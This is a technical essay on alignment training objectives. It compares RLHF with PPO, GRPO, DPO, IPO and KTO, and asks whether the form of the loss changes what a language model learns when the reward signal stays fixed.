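# Does the form of a training objective matter in alignment, beyond the reward signal?

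## What is in a training objective besides the reward?

Developers first train a large language model to predict text, using a very large body of writing (pretraining). They then train it further so that its answers follow instructions, stay truthful and avoid harm (alignment training). This second stage requires a signal of which answers are good. People can compare answers in pairs, another model can score them, or a program can check whether the answer to a maths problem is right. To train on the signal, developers have to build it into a training objective, a formula whose value an optimiser raises or lowers by adjusting the model's parameters. An objective that the optimiser lowers is called a loss. Developers can build the same signal into many different objectives.

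Training objectives differ in how strongly they raise or lower the probability of each response, where the responses come from, and how far they let the model move from its starting point. Labs need to know whether these differences change what a model learns when the reward signal is the same, because the answer determines whether they should spend their money on better labels alone or also work on the loss.

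### From preference labels to a reward

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and multiplying these along a whole response $y$ gives the probability of that response, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. Seen as a distribution over responses, the model is a *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning; $\theta$ stands for its parameters. The simplest way to change a policy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of an example response by minimising

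$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

SFT needs someone to supply good examples, and nothing in its formula marks any response as bad. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, a talk on preference data, says people can reliably pick the better of two answers long before they could write it. So developers collect preference pairs. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard pipeline, in which the SFT model writes two responses to a prompt and a person marks one as better. The preferred response is called $y_w$ and the other $y_l$. Labellers often use a graded scale (eight points for early Claude models), but according to Lambert almost everyone reduces the grade to chosen or rejected before training. This discards how much better the preferred response was, before anyone has picked a loss.

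The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns such comparisons into scores. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that the gap between two rewards fixes the odds of the choice:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A gap of 0 gives each response a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. The model assumes that only gaps matter and that preferences never form a cycle, but *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) notes that human choices violate both assumptions. Developers still use it to train a reward model, $r_\phi$. They take a network, usually the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs one number, and fit it to the pairs by minimising $-\log \sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l))$.

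Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the policy to score well on the reward model without drifting too far:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The second is a KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Here it is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually a frozen copy of the SFT model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from it. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the policy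 can collapse to a few high-scoring answers.

For some tasks, a program can replace the reward model, and this is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses the typical rule for maths, which gives a reward of 1 if the model's answer matches the known answer and 0 otherwise.

### PPO-Clip, GRPO and DPO

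Because a model generates text by picking discrete tokens, an optimiser cannot simply differentiate the RLHF objective. The usual tool for the job has been PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developed for simulated robots and Atari games. Applied to text, it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

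$A_t$ is the advantage, or how much better the outcome after token $t$ was than expected. A second network, the value model, estimates the expected outcome. The ratio $\rho_t$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the snapshot of the policy that generated the response. Maximising the product of $\rho_t$ and $A_t$ makes tokens with positive advantage more likely and tokens with negative advantage less likely.

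The clip limits how much a change in a token's probability can raise the objective. With $\epsilon = 0.2$ and a starting probability of 0.10, there is no further gain from raising a good token's probability above 0.12 or lowering a bad token's below 0.08. Taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms allows training to correct updates that went the wrong way. If a good token's probability has fallen to 0.05, the clipped term is constant and would give no gradient, but the unclipped term is smaller, so it becomes the minimum and training still raises the probability.

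The clip restrains the policy only relative to a recent snapshot, which changes as the policy trains. The KL penalty limits drift from the fixed reference model, and in RLHF developers usually subtract that penalty from the reward at every token before computing advantages.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which drops the value model because it is typically about as large as the policy itself. For each prompt the policy writes a group of $G$ responses, and the group's own average serves as the expectation:

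$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Each response $y_i$ then contributes a term $J_i$, and GRPO maximises the average of these terms over the group and over all prompts:

$$J_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)A_i\big) - \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}[\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}}]\Big\}.$$

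The objective uses the same clipping as PPO. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, and the factor $1/|y_i|$ averages the per-token terms over the response's length. The KL penalty is added to the objective rather than to the reward.

Normalisation makes the advantage of a correct answer depend on the other responses in the group. Suppose a group has eight responses, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of about 1.73. If six are correct, each gets about 0.58. The same reward therefore has about three times the weight on a prompt that the policy usually fails. If all eight are correct, the advantages are all zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this dependence is also why developers often run GRPO with far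 more samples per prompt than PPO. DeepSeekMath used 64 samples per prompt.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips both the reward model and the sampling. It trains the policy straight on the preference pairs by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big), \qquad s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

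The DPO loss is the reward model's loss with $r_\phi(x,y)$ replaced by $s_\theta(x,y)$, the *implicit reward*, which is positive when the policy gives a response a higher probability than the reference model does. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under ideal conditions, the policy that minimises this loss also maximises the RLHF objective.

The gradient raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, and it weights each pair according to how the policy currently ranks the two responses. Every pair has a weight of one half at the start, when the policy and reference model are identical. The weight falls to 0.12 once the implicit reward favours the chosen response by 2, and rises to 0.88 if it favours the rejected response by 2. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the policy still gets wrong. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate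 even with the same preference labels.

### What can vary while the reward signal stays fixed

These losses look quite unlike each other on the page. *DeepSeekMath* shows that their gradients share one template:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} c_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right].$$

Every method raises or lowers token probabilities. The methods differ in which responses they draw from $\mathcal{D}$ and what coefficient $c_t$ they put on each token. In SFT the coefficient is always 1.

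The most visible choice is how to turn a response's score into a weight. Online rejection sampling raises all correct responses equally and ignores wrong ones, while GRPO also pushes the wrong ones down. GRPO did better in DeepSeekMath's trial on a small model, but it used scores from a trained reward model while rejection sampling used a correctness rule, so the reward signal differed as well as the form of the objective. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of loss for preference data. Pairwise losses, such as DPO, depend only on the gap between two responses, while pointwise losses push the chosen response up and the rejected one down independently of that gap.

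The responses can come from the current policy (on-policy training) or from a fixed set collected earlier (offline training). PPO and GRPO are normally on-policy and DPO is normally offline, though the DPO formula also allows a developer to collect new pairs during training.

The constraint that keeps the policy near the reference model also varies, even between papers that use the same name for their method. DeepSeekMath used GRPO with a KL coefficient of 0.04, while *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) omits the KL term. DPO has no separate penalty. Raheja and Pochhi stress that DPO's constraint holds only at the optimal solution and does not restrain the policy before it gets there.

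Credit assignment is harder to separate from the reward signal. When a response gets a single score at the end, GRPO gives every token the same advantage, while PPO uses its value model to estimate an advantage for each token. Both methods distribute the same information from that score. DeepSeekMath also tried scoring each reasoning step, which requires a different reward model and so adds information missing from the final score. Any gain from step-by-step scores may therefore come from the richer signal rather than from how credit is assigned.

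The last component is the prompt that precedes a response in training. A developer can change it, but it is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear in any loss formula. Conditional SFT, for example, puts a control token before each response to mark it as good or bad, trains on all of the responses, and then supplies the "good" token whenever the model is in use. The responses and labels are unchanged, but the model learns to produce good text after the "good" token and bad text after the "bad" one.

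### Inductive bias

Any of these choices can matter only if more than one solution fits the training signal, which is nearly always the case. Suppose a friend has praised three restaurants, all Italian and all cheap. One person goes looking for another Italian place, and a second person looks for another cheap one. Both rules fit everything the friend said, but an expensive Italian restaurant fits only the first. The habit of going by cuisine, or by price, is an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the evidence equally well.

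Preference data contain many such ties. If labellers favoured responses that were both more accurate and longer, a policy can satisfy their labels by becoming more accurate, more long-winded, or both. The reward signal does not distinguish between these outcomes, at least on the training examples. Which one training produces depends partly on the pretrained model, and may also depend on the form of the objective. Researchers disagree about how much each matters.

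### Three positions

Some researchers think the reward, or the preference data behind it, matters most. The best support comes from *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which varied one training ingredient at a time on a model with 13 billion parameters. With DPO as the fixed method, the average benchmark score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 preference datasets. With the data fixed, switching from DPO to PPO added 0.7 points on average. The data made a much larger difference, but this doesn't make the method irrelevant, and Ivison and colleagues conclude that every ingredient matters. The effect of switching to PPO was also larger in some areas, with a gain of 2.9 points in coding and a loss of 2.5 in truthfulness. Improving the reward model helped little overall. A larger one trained on the same data did far better on a direct test of reward models but raised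 the policy's average score only from 62.2 to 62.8, with a clear gain in maths.

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue in *KTO* that the form of the objective matters too. They tested KTO, a pointwise loss that needs only a good-or-bad label for each response, and concluded from the results that "the inductive biases of alignment objectives are critical to their success". They think that no loss is best in every setting and that developers should choose one to suit their own rather than use a default.

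A third view is that the pretrained model and the data matter most. It is stated most clearly in a comment by Shah (2021), in *[AN #156]: the Scaling Hypothesis*, an issue of a newsletter on alignment research. Shah argued that the choice of a pretraining objective involves perhaps tens of bits of information and the dataset millions, so any reasonable objective should give roughly the same model. Shah called one step of this argument weak. A commenter raised a good objection about inductive bias, that two programming languages can express all the same programs and still make very different programs easy to write. In the discussion that followed, Shah granted that the argument does not establish its conclusion.

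Shah was also writing about pretraining, and the argument needs further support to apply to alignment losses. It relies on having more data points than parameters, so that the data determine the model. Ivison and colleagues trained 13 billion parameters on at most about 61,000 preference pairs in their comparison of PPO with DPO, so the data constrained the model very little. A defender of the third view has to argue that the pretrained model supplies the remaining constraints. *DeepSeekMath* provides some evidence for this. Its reinforcement learning improved the majority answer among several samples but not the chance that at least one sample was correct. The training seems to have made the model more reliable at producing answers it could already find. This is weak evidence at most, because it comes from one model with 7 billion parameters on two maths benchmarks.

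### A fair comparison

To find out what the form of the objective contributes, an experimenter should vary the form while holding the signal, the data and the starting model fixed, and tune every variant equally.

PPO uses the preference labels to train a reward model, which then scores the policy's responses, while DPO trains the policy on the labels directly. To match the data, Ivison and colleagues trained PPO's reward model on exactly the pairs that DPO received and drew PPO's prompts from the same dataset. The responses still differed, because the policy generates its own responses in PPO. When an experiment varies where the responses come from, "the same data" can only mean the same prompts and the same source of judgement.

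Comparisons most often go wrong because the methods are not tuned equally well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, rightly says that methods need not share settings, but each must get a comparable opportunity to perform well. Sharing settings can be unfair. The best learning rate for KTO is usually two to ten times the best one for DPO, yet Ethayarajh and colleagues ran most of their experiments at DPO's default, which if anything put KTO, their own method, at a disadvantage. Papers probably favour their own method more often. In the maths experiments of *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), only the new method and its variant got a search over settings, and they ended up with a learning rate ten times that of all the baselines. A win could then come from the loss or from the search. Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned more fairly,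 trying at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates for every loss, and many of the advantages reported in earlier papers disappeared.

The original PPO experiments show that comparing objectives at a single setting can mislead. Schulman and colleagues trained simulated robots on seven tasks with the same rewards and network, changing only what limited each update. On a scale where a random policy scores 0, training with no limit scored −0.39, the best clipped version 0.82, and the best version with a KL penalty instead of the clip 0.74. But clipping with $\epsilon = 0.3$ scored only 0.70, so an experimenter who tried only that value against a well-chosen penalty would have ranked the penalty higher.

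## Should different losses with the same reward give the same model?

In theory, objectives that look as different as those of RLHF and DPO can have the same solution. The proof depends on several assumptions, and if one of them fails, the form of the objective can change what the model learns.

### The best policy for a given reward

The RLHF objective is the policy's average reward minus $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the reference model. Suppose for now that the policy can be any distribution over responses at all. The best one is then

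$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Each response starts with its reference probability, which the formula multiplies by $\exp(r/\beta)$. Dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the results add up to 1. To see why no other policy does better, divide the objective by $\beta$ and put both of its terms under one average:

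$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = \log Z(x) - \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big].$$

The policy does not affect $\log Z(x)$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the only maximum is at $\pi = \pi^*$.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A has a reward of 1 and the others have 0. With $\beta = 1$, the formula multiplies A's probability by 2.72 and leaves the others unchanged, which gives 1.36, 0.3 and 0.2. Dividing these by their sum gives the optimal probabilities, which are about 0.73, 0.16 and 0.11. B and C keep their ratio of 3 to 2 because they have the same reward. Halving $\beta$ would raise A's probability to about 0.88.

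### Deriving the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues ran this formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy that is optimal for it:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model, since it is a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the gap between two rewards for the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ cancels in the gap:

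$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

In the example, the first term, for A, is about 0.38, and the second, for B, is about −0.62. They differ by 1, as do the true rewards of A and B.

Putting this expression into the reward model's loss, with the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, gives the DPO loss. DPO is therefore reward modelling with the policy as the reward model. The cancelled term depends only on the prompt, and Rafailov and colleagues proved that adding such a term to the reward changes neither the preference probabilities nor the optimal policy.

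### What has to hold for the two methods to agree

The derivation lets the policy be any distribution, so a real model has to be expressive enough to come close to $\pi^*$. There have to be enough comparisons to estimate how often people prefer one response to another, and they have to cover all the responses the policy could give. The optimiser also has to reach the minimum of each loss.

The remaining condition is that people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) proved that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum even when preferences violate this condition, provided that the reward model's loss has a minimum at finite rewards. If human preferences run in a cycle, for example, both methods fit the same wrong reward and arrive at the same policy. When preferences do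 follow Bradley–Terry, the policy that both methods reach is also the best one for the reward that people really have.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that equivalence also requires the RLHF optimum to give the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. The optimum can fail this condition. Suppose the reference model makes the rejected response ten times as likely as the preferred one, the reward gap is 1 and $\beta$ is 1. The optimum multiplies the preferred response's relative odds by 2.72, which leaves the rejected response 3.7 times as likely. Yang and colleagues conclude that the two methods pursue different objectives in such cases. This is hard to accept, because the substitution that produces the DPO loss is algebra and holds whichever response the optimum favours, and the proof by Azar and colleagues doesn't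 need the condition. With enough data, DPO would reach the same ratio of 3.7. Yang and colleagues have found that the DPO loss can fall while the policy still ranks a pair the wrong way round, but RLHF shares this weakness.

### When a response is missing from the data

In the example with A, B and C, suppose the dataset contains only comparisons of A with B, all of which A wins. A policy can then have a DPO loss close to zero while almost always giving C, a response nobody has judged. For example, a policy that gives A a probability of 0.01, B one in a million and C about 0.99 has a loss of 0.0002. The loss is 0.69 at the start of training and 0.31 at the optimum for the true rewards.

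This happens because the DPO loss depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's, relative to the same ratio in the reference model. Here A is 10,000 times as likely as B. A good policy, with A at 0.9999 and B at 0.0001, would have practically the same loss.

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) proves that the policies that reward modelling plus PPO can produce are a proper subset of those that minimise the DPO loss. They are a subset because, by the derivation above, the optimal policy for any reward that minimises the reward model's loss also minimises the DPO loss. To show that the subset is proper, the paper gives an example, again with three responses and data on only two. A policy that gives the third response a probability of 0.9 can minimise the DPO loss, but PPO cannot produce it, because the reference model gives that response a probability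 of zero, and multiplying zero by $\exp(r/\beta)$ still gives zero.

That last step makes the theorem weaker than it first appears. A language model's output layer gives every token some probability, so no response has a probability of exactly zero. In the example here, C has a reference probability of 0.2, so the RLHF pipeline can also reach the bad policy. The reward model was not trained on C either, and if it happened to score C 5.5 points above A, the RLHF optimum would make C 99 times as likely as A.

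RLHF still discourages the bad policy in a way that DPO doesn't. It evaluates the policy on the responses the policy generates, so the KL penalty lowers the score of a policy that keeps producing C. With the true rewards and $\beta = 1$, the bad policy scores about −1.5 on the RLHF objective, while the unchanged reference model scores 0.5. PPO moves toward the bad policy only if the reward model makes a large mistake about C. DPO can lead to the bad policy without such a mistake because its loss doesn't include C. Whether training moves probability to C depends on how updates for A and B affect other responses through the network's shared parameters. Researchers have measured drops in the probability of preferred responses that are consistent with this.

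Xu and colleagues also tested the idea with small networks on a made-up task of eight prompts and eight responses. DPO raised the probability of one response that its data did not cover from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also wrongly gave high scores to some uncovered responses, but PPO's KL penalty kept their probabilities low.

### IPO and the finite margin

Even with full coverage, unanimous labels can cause a problem. If people always prefer A to B, the Bradley–Terry model can match them only with an infinite reward gap. The optimal policy then gives B a probability of zero, whatever the value of $\beta$. Azar and colleagues point out that this happens easily in real datasets. If 80% of people prefer A, three labellers will still all choose it about half the time, and many datasets have only one label per pair.

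In theory, reward modelling plus PPO has the same flaw. Azar and colleagues suggest that in practice, developers regularise the reward model and never fit it perfectly, so its reward gaps stay finite and the KL penalty still constrains the policy during PPO. DPO lacks this accidental protection because it has no separate reward model.

Azar and colleagues proposed a replacement called identity preference optimisation (IPO), with the loss

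$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

The DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the two log-ratios grows. IPO sets a target for the gap, $1/(2\beta)$, and penalises the policy for overshooting it. If the reference model gives responses A and B a probability of 0.5 each and the labels always favour A, DPO drives A's probability to 1 for every value of $\beta$. IPO gives A a probability of 0.62 when $\beta = 1$ and 0.51 when $\beta = 10$.

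One of their simulations drew 1,000 random comparisons among 1,000 responses. People were indifferent among the responses, so the correct result was to leave the reference model unchanged. Some responses won all their comparisons by luck. DPO concentrated the policy on a few of them, and raising $\beta$ hardly helped. IPO stayed close to the reference model when $\beta$ was high but moved away from it when $\beta$ was low. With more comparisons per response, both methods approached the correct result, and IPO needed far fewer. The simulation has no prompts or text, and its policy is a list of 1,000 adjustable numbers. In a language model, training on one response also changes the probabilities of others, which could make the effect of lucky wins smaller or larger.

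IPO does not solve the coverage problem. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that when a response is missing from the comparisons, a policy can minimise the IPO loss and still be arbitrarily far from the reference model in KL divergence. As in DPO, the loss fixes the ratio between the probabilities of A and B but allows C to take any share of the total. IPO's fixed target can also be too small. According to *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024), a policy with zero IPO loss still ranks a pair wrongly if the reference model favours the rejected response by more than the target.

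IPO can also be read as using a different reward from DPO. Its loss comes from an RLHF objective in which a response's reward is its *win rate*, the probability that people prefer it to a response drawn from the source of the comparison data. DPO's reward is on a log-odds scale, where going from a 90% to a 99% chance of beating a given opponent adds 2.4, slightly more than the 2.2 for going from 50% to 90%. On the win-rate scale, the same steps add 0.09 and 0.40, so IPO puts much less weight on turning a near-certain win into a certain one. IPO's reward also depends on the opponents, as *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) makes explicit. If a developer adds many weak responses to the comparison set, the win rates change even though nobody's opinion of any response has changed.

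### One family of losses

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, showed that DPO and IPO belong to a large family of losses that depend on $z$, the gap between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses. Almost any convex function of $z$ that is decreasing at zero can serve as a preference loss. Statisticians have studied such functions for decades as ways to train classifiers. Tang and colleagues compared six of these losses.

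| Loss | Formula | Effect once $z$ is large |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | $\log(1+e^{-z})$ | Keeps raising $z$, more and more weakly |
| Exponential | $e^{-z}$ | Keeps raising $z$, more and more weakly |
| Savage | $1/(1+e^{z})^2$ | Keeps raising $z$, more and more weakly |
| Hinge (a method called SLiC) | $\max(0,\,1-z)$ | Stops at $z = 1$ |
| Truncated quadratic | $\max(0,\,1-z)^2$ | Stops at $z = 1$ |
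| Squared (IPO) | $(z-1)^2$ | Pulls $z$ back to 1 |

The squared loss is IPO with $\beta$ on a different scale. Tang and colleagues extended the DPO result to every loss in the family, proving that the policy that minimises the preference loss is the one that RLHF would produce from a reward model trained with the same function. The six losses can still have different optima, because each can fit a different reward to the same labels, as the logistic and squared losses do.

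The smooth losses behave alike near the start of training. While $z$ is small, they all amount to a push towards the preferred response plus a penalty on the squared gap between the log-ratios. They differ in the relative strength of the penalty, which a developer can adjust through $\beta$. By Tang and colleagues' formula, DPO with $\beta = 2$ starts out like the squared loss with $\beta = 1$.

To see whether the differences matter later on, Tang and colleagues trained models to summarise text with all six losses and many values of $\beta$. A separate 11-billion-parameter model stood in for the true human judge. For every loss, the summaries first improved and then got worse as the policy moved away from its starting point. The peaks were about equally high and came at about the same KL divergence. The best $\beta$ was around 1 for the squared and truncated quadratic losses and around 10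 for most of the others, so comparing the losses at a single value would have misleadingly favoured some of them. In a second test, with another language model as the judge, the losses again performed about equally well, and the choice of $\beta$ mattered more than the choice of loss.

This is good evidence that the exact curve matters little for pairwise losses on a task like summarisation. It is weaker evidence about pointwise losses or on-policy training, because all six methods used the same fixed pairs and depended only on the gap between two responses. They also share a limitation of DPO, which is that the penalty on the squared gap applies to pairs in the dataset, whereas the RLHF penalty applies to the policy's own responses. In the summarisation runs, the two measures rose together when $\beta$ was large, but when $\beta$ was small the policy moved further and the measures were less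 closely related.

### When the model cannot represent the optimum

All the results so far let the policy take any shape. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, showed what can go wrong without that freedom, even with unlimited data and perfect Bradley–Terry labels. Their example has three responses with rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with a single adjustable number $\theta$:

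$$\pi_\theta = \frac{1}{Z}\big(e^{\theta},\; e^{-\theta},\; 1\big).$$

At $\theta = 0$ all three responses are equally likely. Raising $\theta$ makes the first more likely and the second, which is the best, less likely. Suppose most comparisons are between the first response and the third. The first usually wins, so DPO raises $\theta$ to fit those comparisons. This makes the best response less likely, and the policy's average reward falls below its starting value. RLHF with an accurate reward model would lower $\theta$, because it optimizes the average reward of the policy's responses. DPO would lower $\theta$ too if every pair appeared equally often in the dataset. The two datasets reflect the same preferences and differ only in how often each pair appears.

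Gopalan and colleagues proved that DPO generally finds the reward closest to the true one among those the policy can express, weighting each preference pair by its frequency in the data. These frequencies make no difference if the policy can express the true reward exactly, but otherwise they can change the result. To correct this, the researchers added extra variables to the DPO loss, and they report that the new version matched held-out human preferences better than DPO did.

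In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) show that, with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, whether RLHF or DPO performs better depends on what the reward model and the policy can represent. If the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy cannot represent the optimum, RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better. If only the reward model is limited, DPO does at least as well and sometimes better, because it learns from people's preferences without a separate reward model. If both are limited, either method can do better, unless the two models can express exactly the same rewards, in which case the methods perform equally well.

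Shi and colleagues think the first case is more common. A reward model only has to score a finished response. A policy chooses one token at a time, so its probabilities for the first token must already reflect how well every possible continuation would turn out. This is more complicated to learn, and they showed that it can also take more data. They built a two-token task in which the reward depends on only $k$ out of $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, the reward model's error is roughly $k\log d/n$ and DPO's is roughly $d/n$, which is much larger when few features matter. The reward model has this advantage only if its training method is designed to find solutions that use few features. Ordinary reward-model training does not do this explicitly, so the size of the advantage in practice is an open question.

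Their experiments agreed with the theory. They used GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, and weakened either the policy or the reward model by freezing some of its layers. RLHF did better when they weakened the policy, and a version of DPO that collects new pairs during training did better when they weakened the reward model. However, freezing half of a small model weakens it drastically. Shi and colleagues cite the comparison by Ivison and colleagues as evidence at a larger scale, but PPO's average lead there was small, and many things other than a limited policy could explain it.

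### Is the form just a reward under another name?

Someone could accept all of this and still hold that only the reward matters. Developers who use PPO usually subtract the KL penalty from the reward, so changing $\beta$ arguably changes the reward. Similarly, an entropy bonus, which encourages the policy to spread its probability over many responses, amounts to adding a multiple of $-\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to the reward. IPO is RLHF with win rates as the reward, so choosing it over DPO is partly a decision about what to maximise.

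For these components the objection is largely right. When two losses produce different models, a useful first check is whether the losses encode different goals. Unlike a reward signal, however, the added terms change with the policy. A response's KL-adjusted reward falls as the policy makes the response more likely, even though nobody's judgement of it has changed. Two developers with identical labels can choose different values of $\beta$, and better labelling would not settle which is right.

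If the objection covers every difference, no experiment could show that anything besides the reward mattered. By the formula for the optimum, any policy $\pi$ that gives each response some probability is the best one for the reward $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. So whatever a training run produces, someone can name a reward afterwards that the result maximises. A fairer test is whether a developer could have written the extra reward down before training, as they could with a KL penalty, an entropy bonus or IPO's win rate.

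Clipping fails this test because it changes the path training takes, and therefore where a run of limited length ends up, but not which policy is best. It has no effect when the policy equals its recent snapshot. GRPO's normalisation also fails, because it gives a correct answer a weight that depends on the rest of its group, which no fixed score can reproduce. In the example from Gopalan and colleagues, the pair counts decide whether DPO makes the best response more or less likely, and those counts reflect how someone assembled the dataset.

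The objection also doesn't cover the effect of where the responses come from. Training only on comparisons of A and B can end with the probability of C at 0.99 or near zero, at practically the same loss. No labeller expressed a view about C and no developer wrote one into the objective, though one could describe the first result as the effect of a hidden reward for C.

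## Can a better loss make up for a cruder reward?

In theory, models trained on the same labels with different losses can learn different things. Ethayarajh and colleagues went further in their study of KTO, arguing that in practice a loss with the right inductive bias can work well with a very simple reward. They compared this bias to the way people weigh gains and losses.

### Prospect theory

Prospect theory is a model of how people choose between uncertain outcomes. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published it in 1979 and extended it in 1992. According to the theory, people compare an outcome with a *reference point*, such as what they already have, and see it as a gain or a loss. If $z$ is the difference from the reference point in dollars, its value to a typical person is

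$$v(z) = \begin{cases} z^{0.88} & \text{if } z \ge 0, \\ -2.25\,(-z)^{0.88} & \text{if } z < 0. \end{cases}$$

A gain of 100 dollars has a value of about 58, while a loss of 100 dollars has a value of about −129. Because of this difference, called *loss aversion*, a typical person would refuse to bet 100 dollars on a fair coin toss. The exponent makes each further dollar count for less, which is called *diminishing sensitivity*. The first 100 dollars gained add about 58, and the next 100 add only 48.

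The figure of 2.25 is the median from Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, and later estimates are lower. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) cites three meta-analyses with estimates of 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07, where 1 means no loss aversion.

### Human-aware losses

To apply the theory to language models, Ethayarajh and colleagues treated the implicit reward $s_\theta(x,y)$ as the outcome. They defined a *human-aware loss*, or HALO, as any loss of the form

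$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[a_{x,y}\; v\big(s_\theta(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim Q}[s_\theta(x,y')]\big)\Big] + C.$$

The inner average is the reference point, which is the expected implicit reward of responses drawn from some distribution $Q$. The function $v$ turns the difference into a value and must never decrease as the difference grows. The coefficient $a_{x,y}$ sets the weight and sign of each example, and $C$ is a constant. Only $Q$ may depend on the policy or the reference model.

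When the policy and the reference model are identical, every implicit reward is zero, so a HALO must have the same value no matter which model is used for both. DPO meets this condition because its loss always starts at $\log 2$, about 0.69. Its reference point is the implicit reward of the rejected response, and its value function is $\log\sigma$. PPO-Clip also qualifies for a single update with fixed advantages, if the recent snapshot is the reference model. Its value function is the clipped probability ratio.

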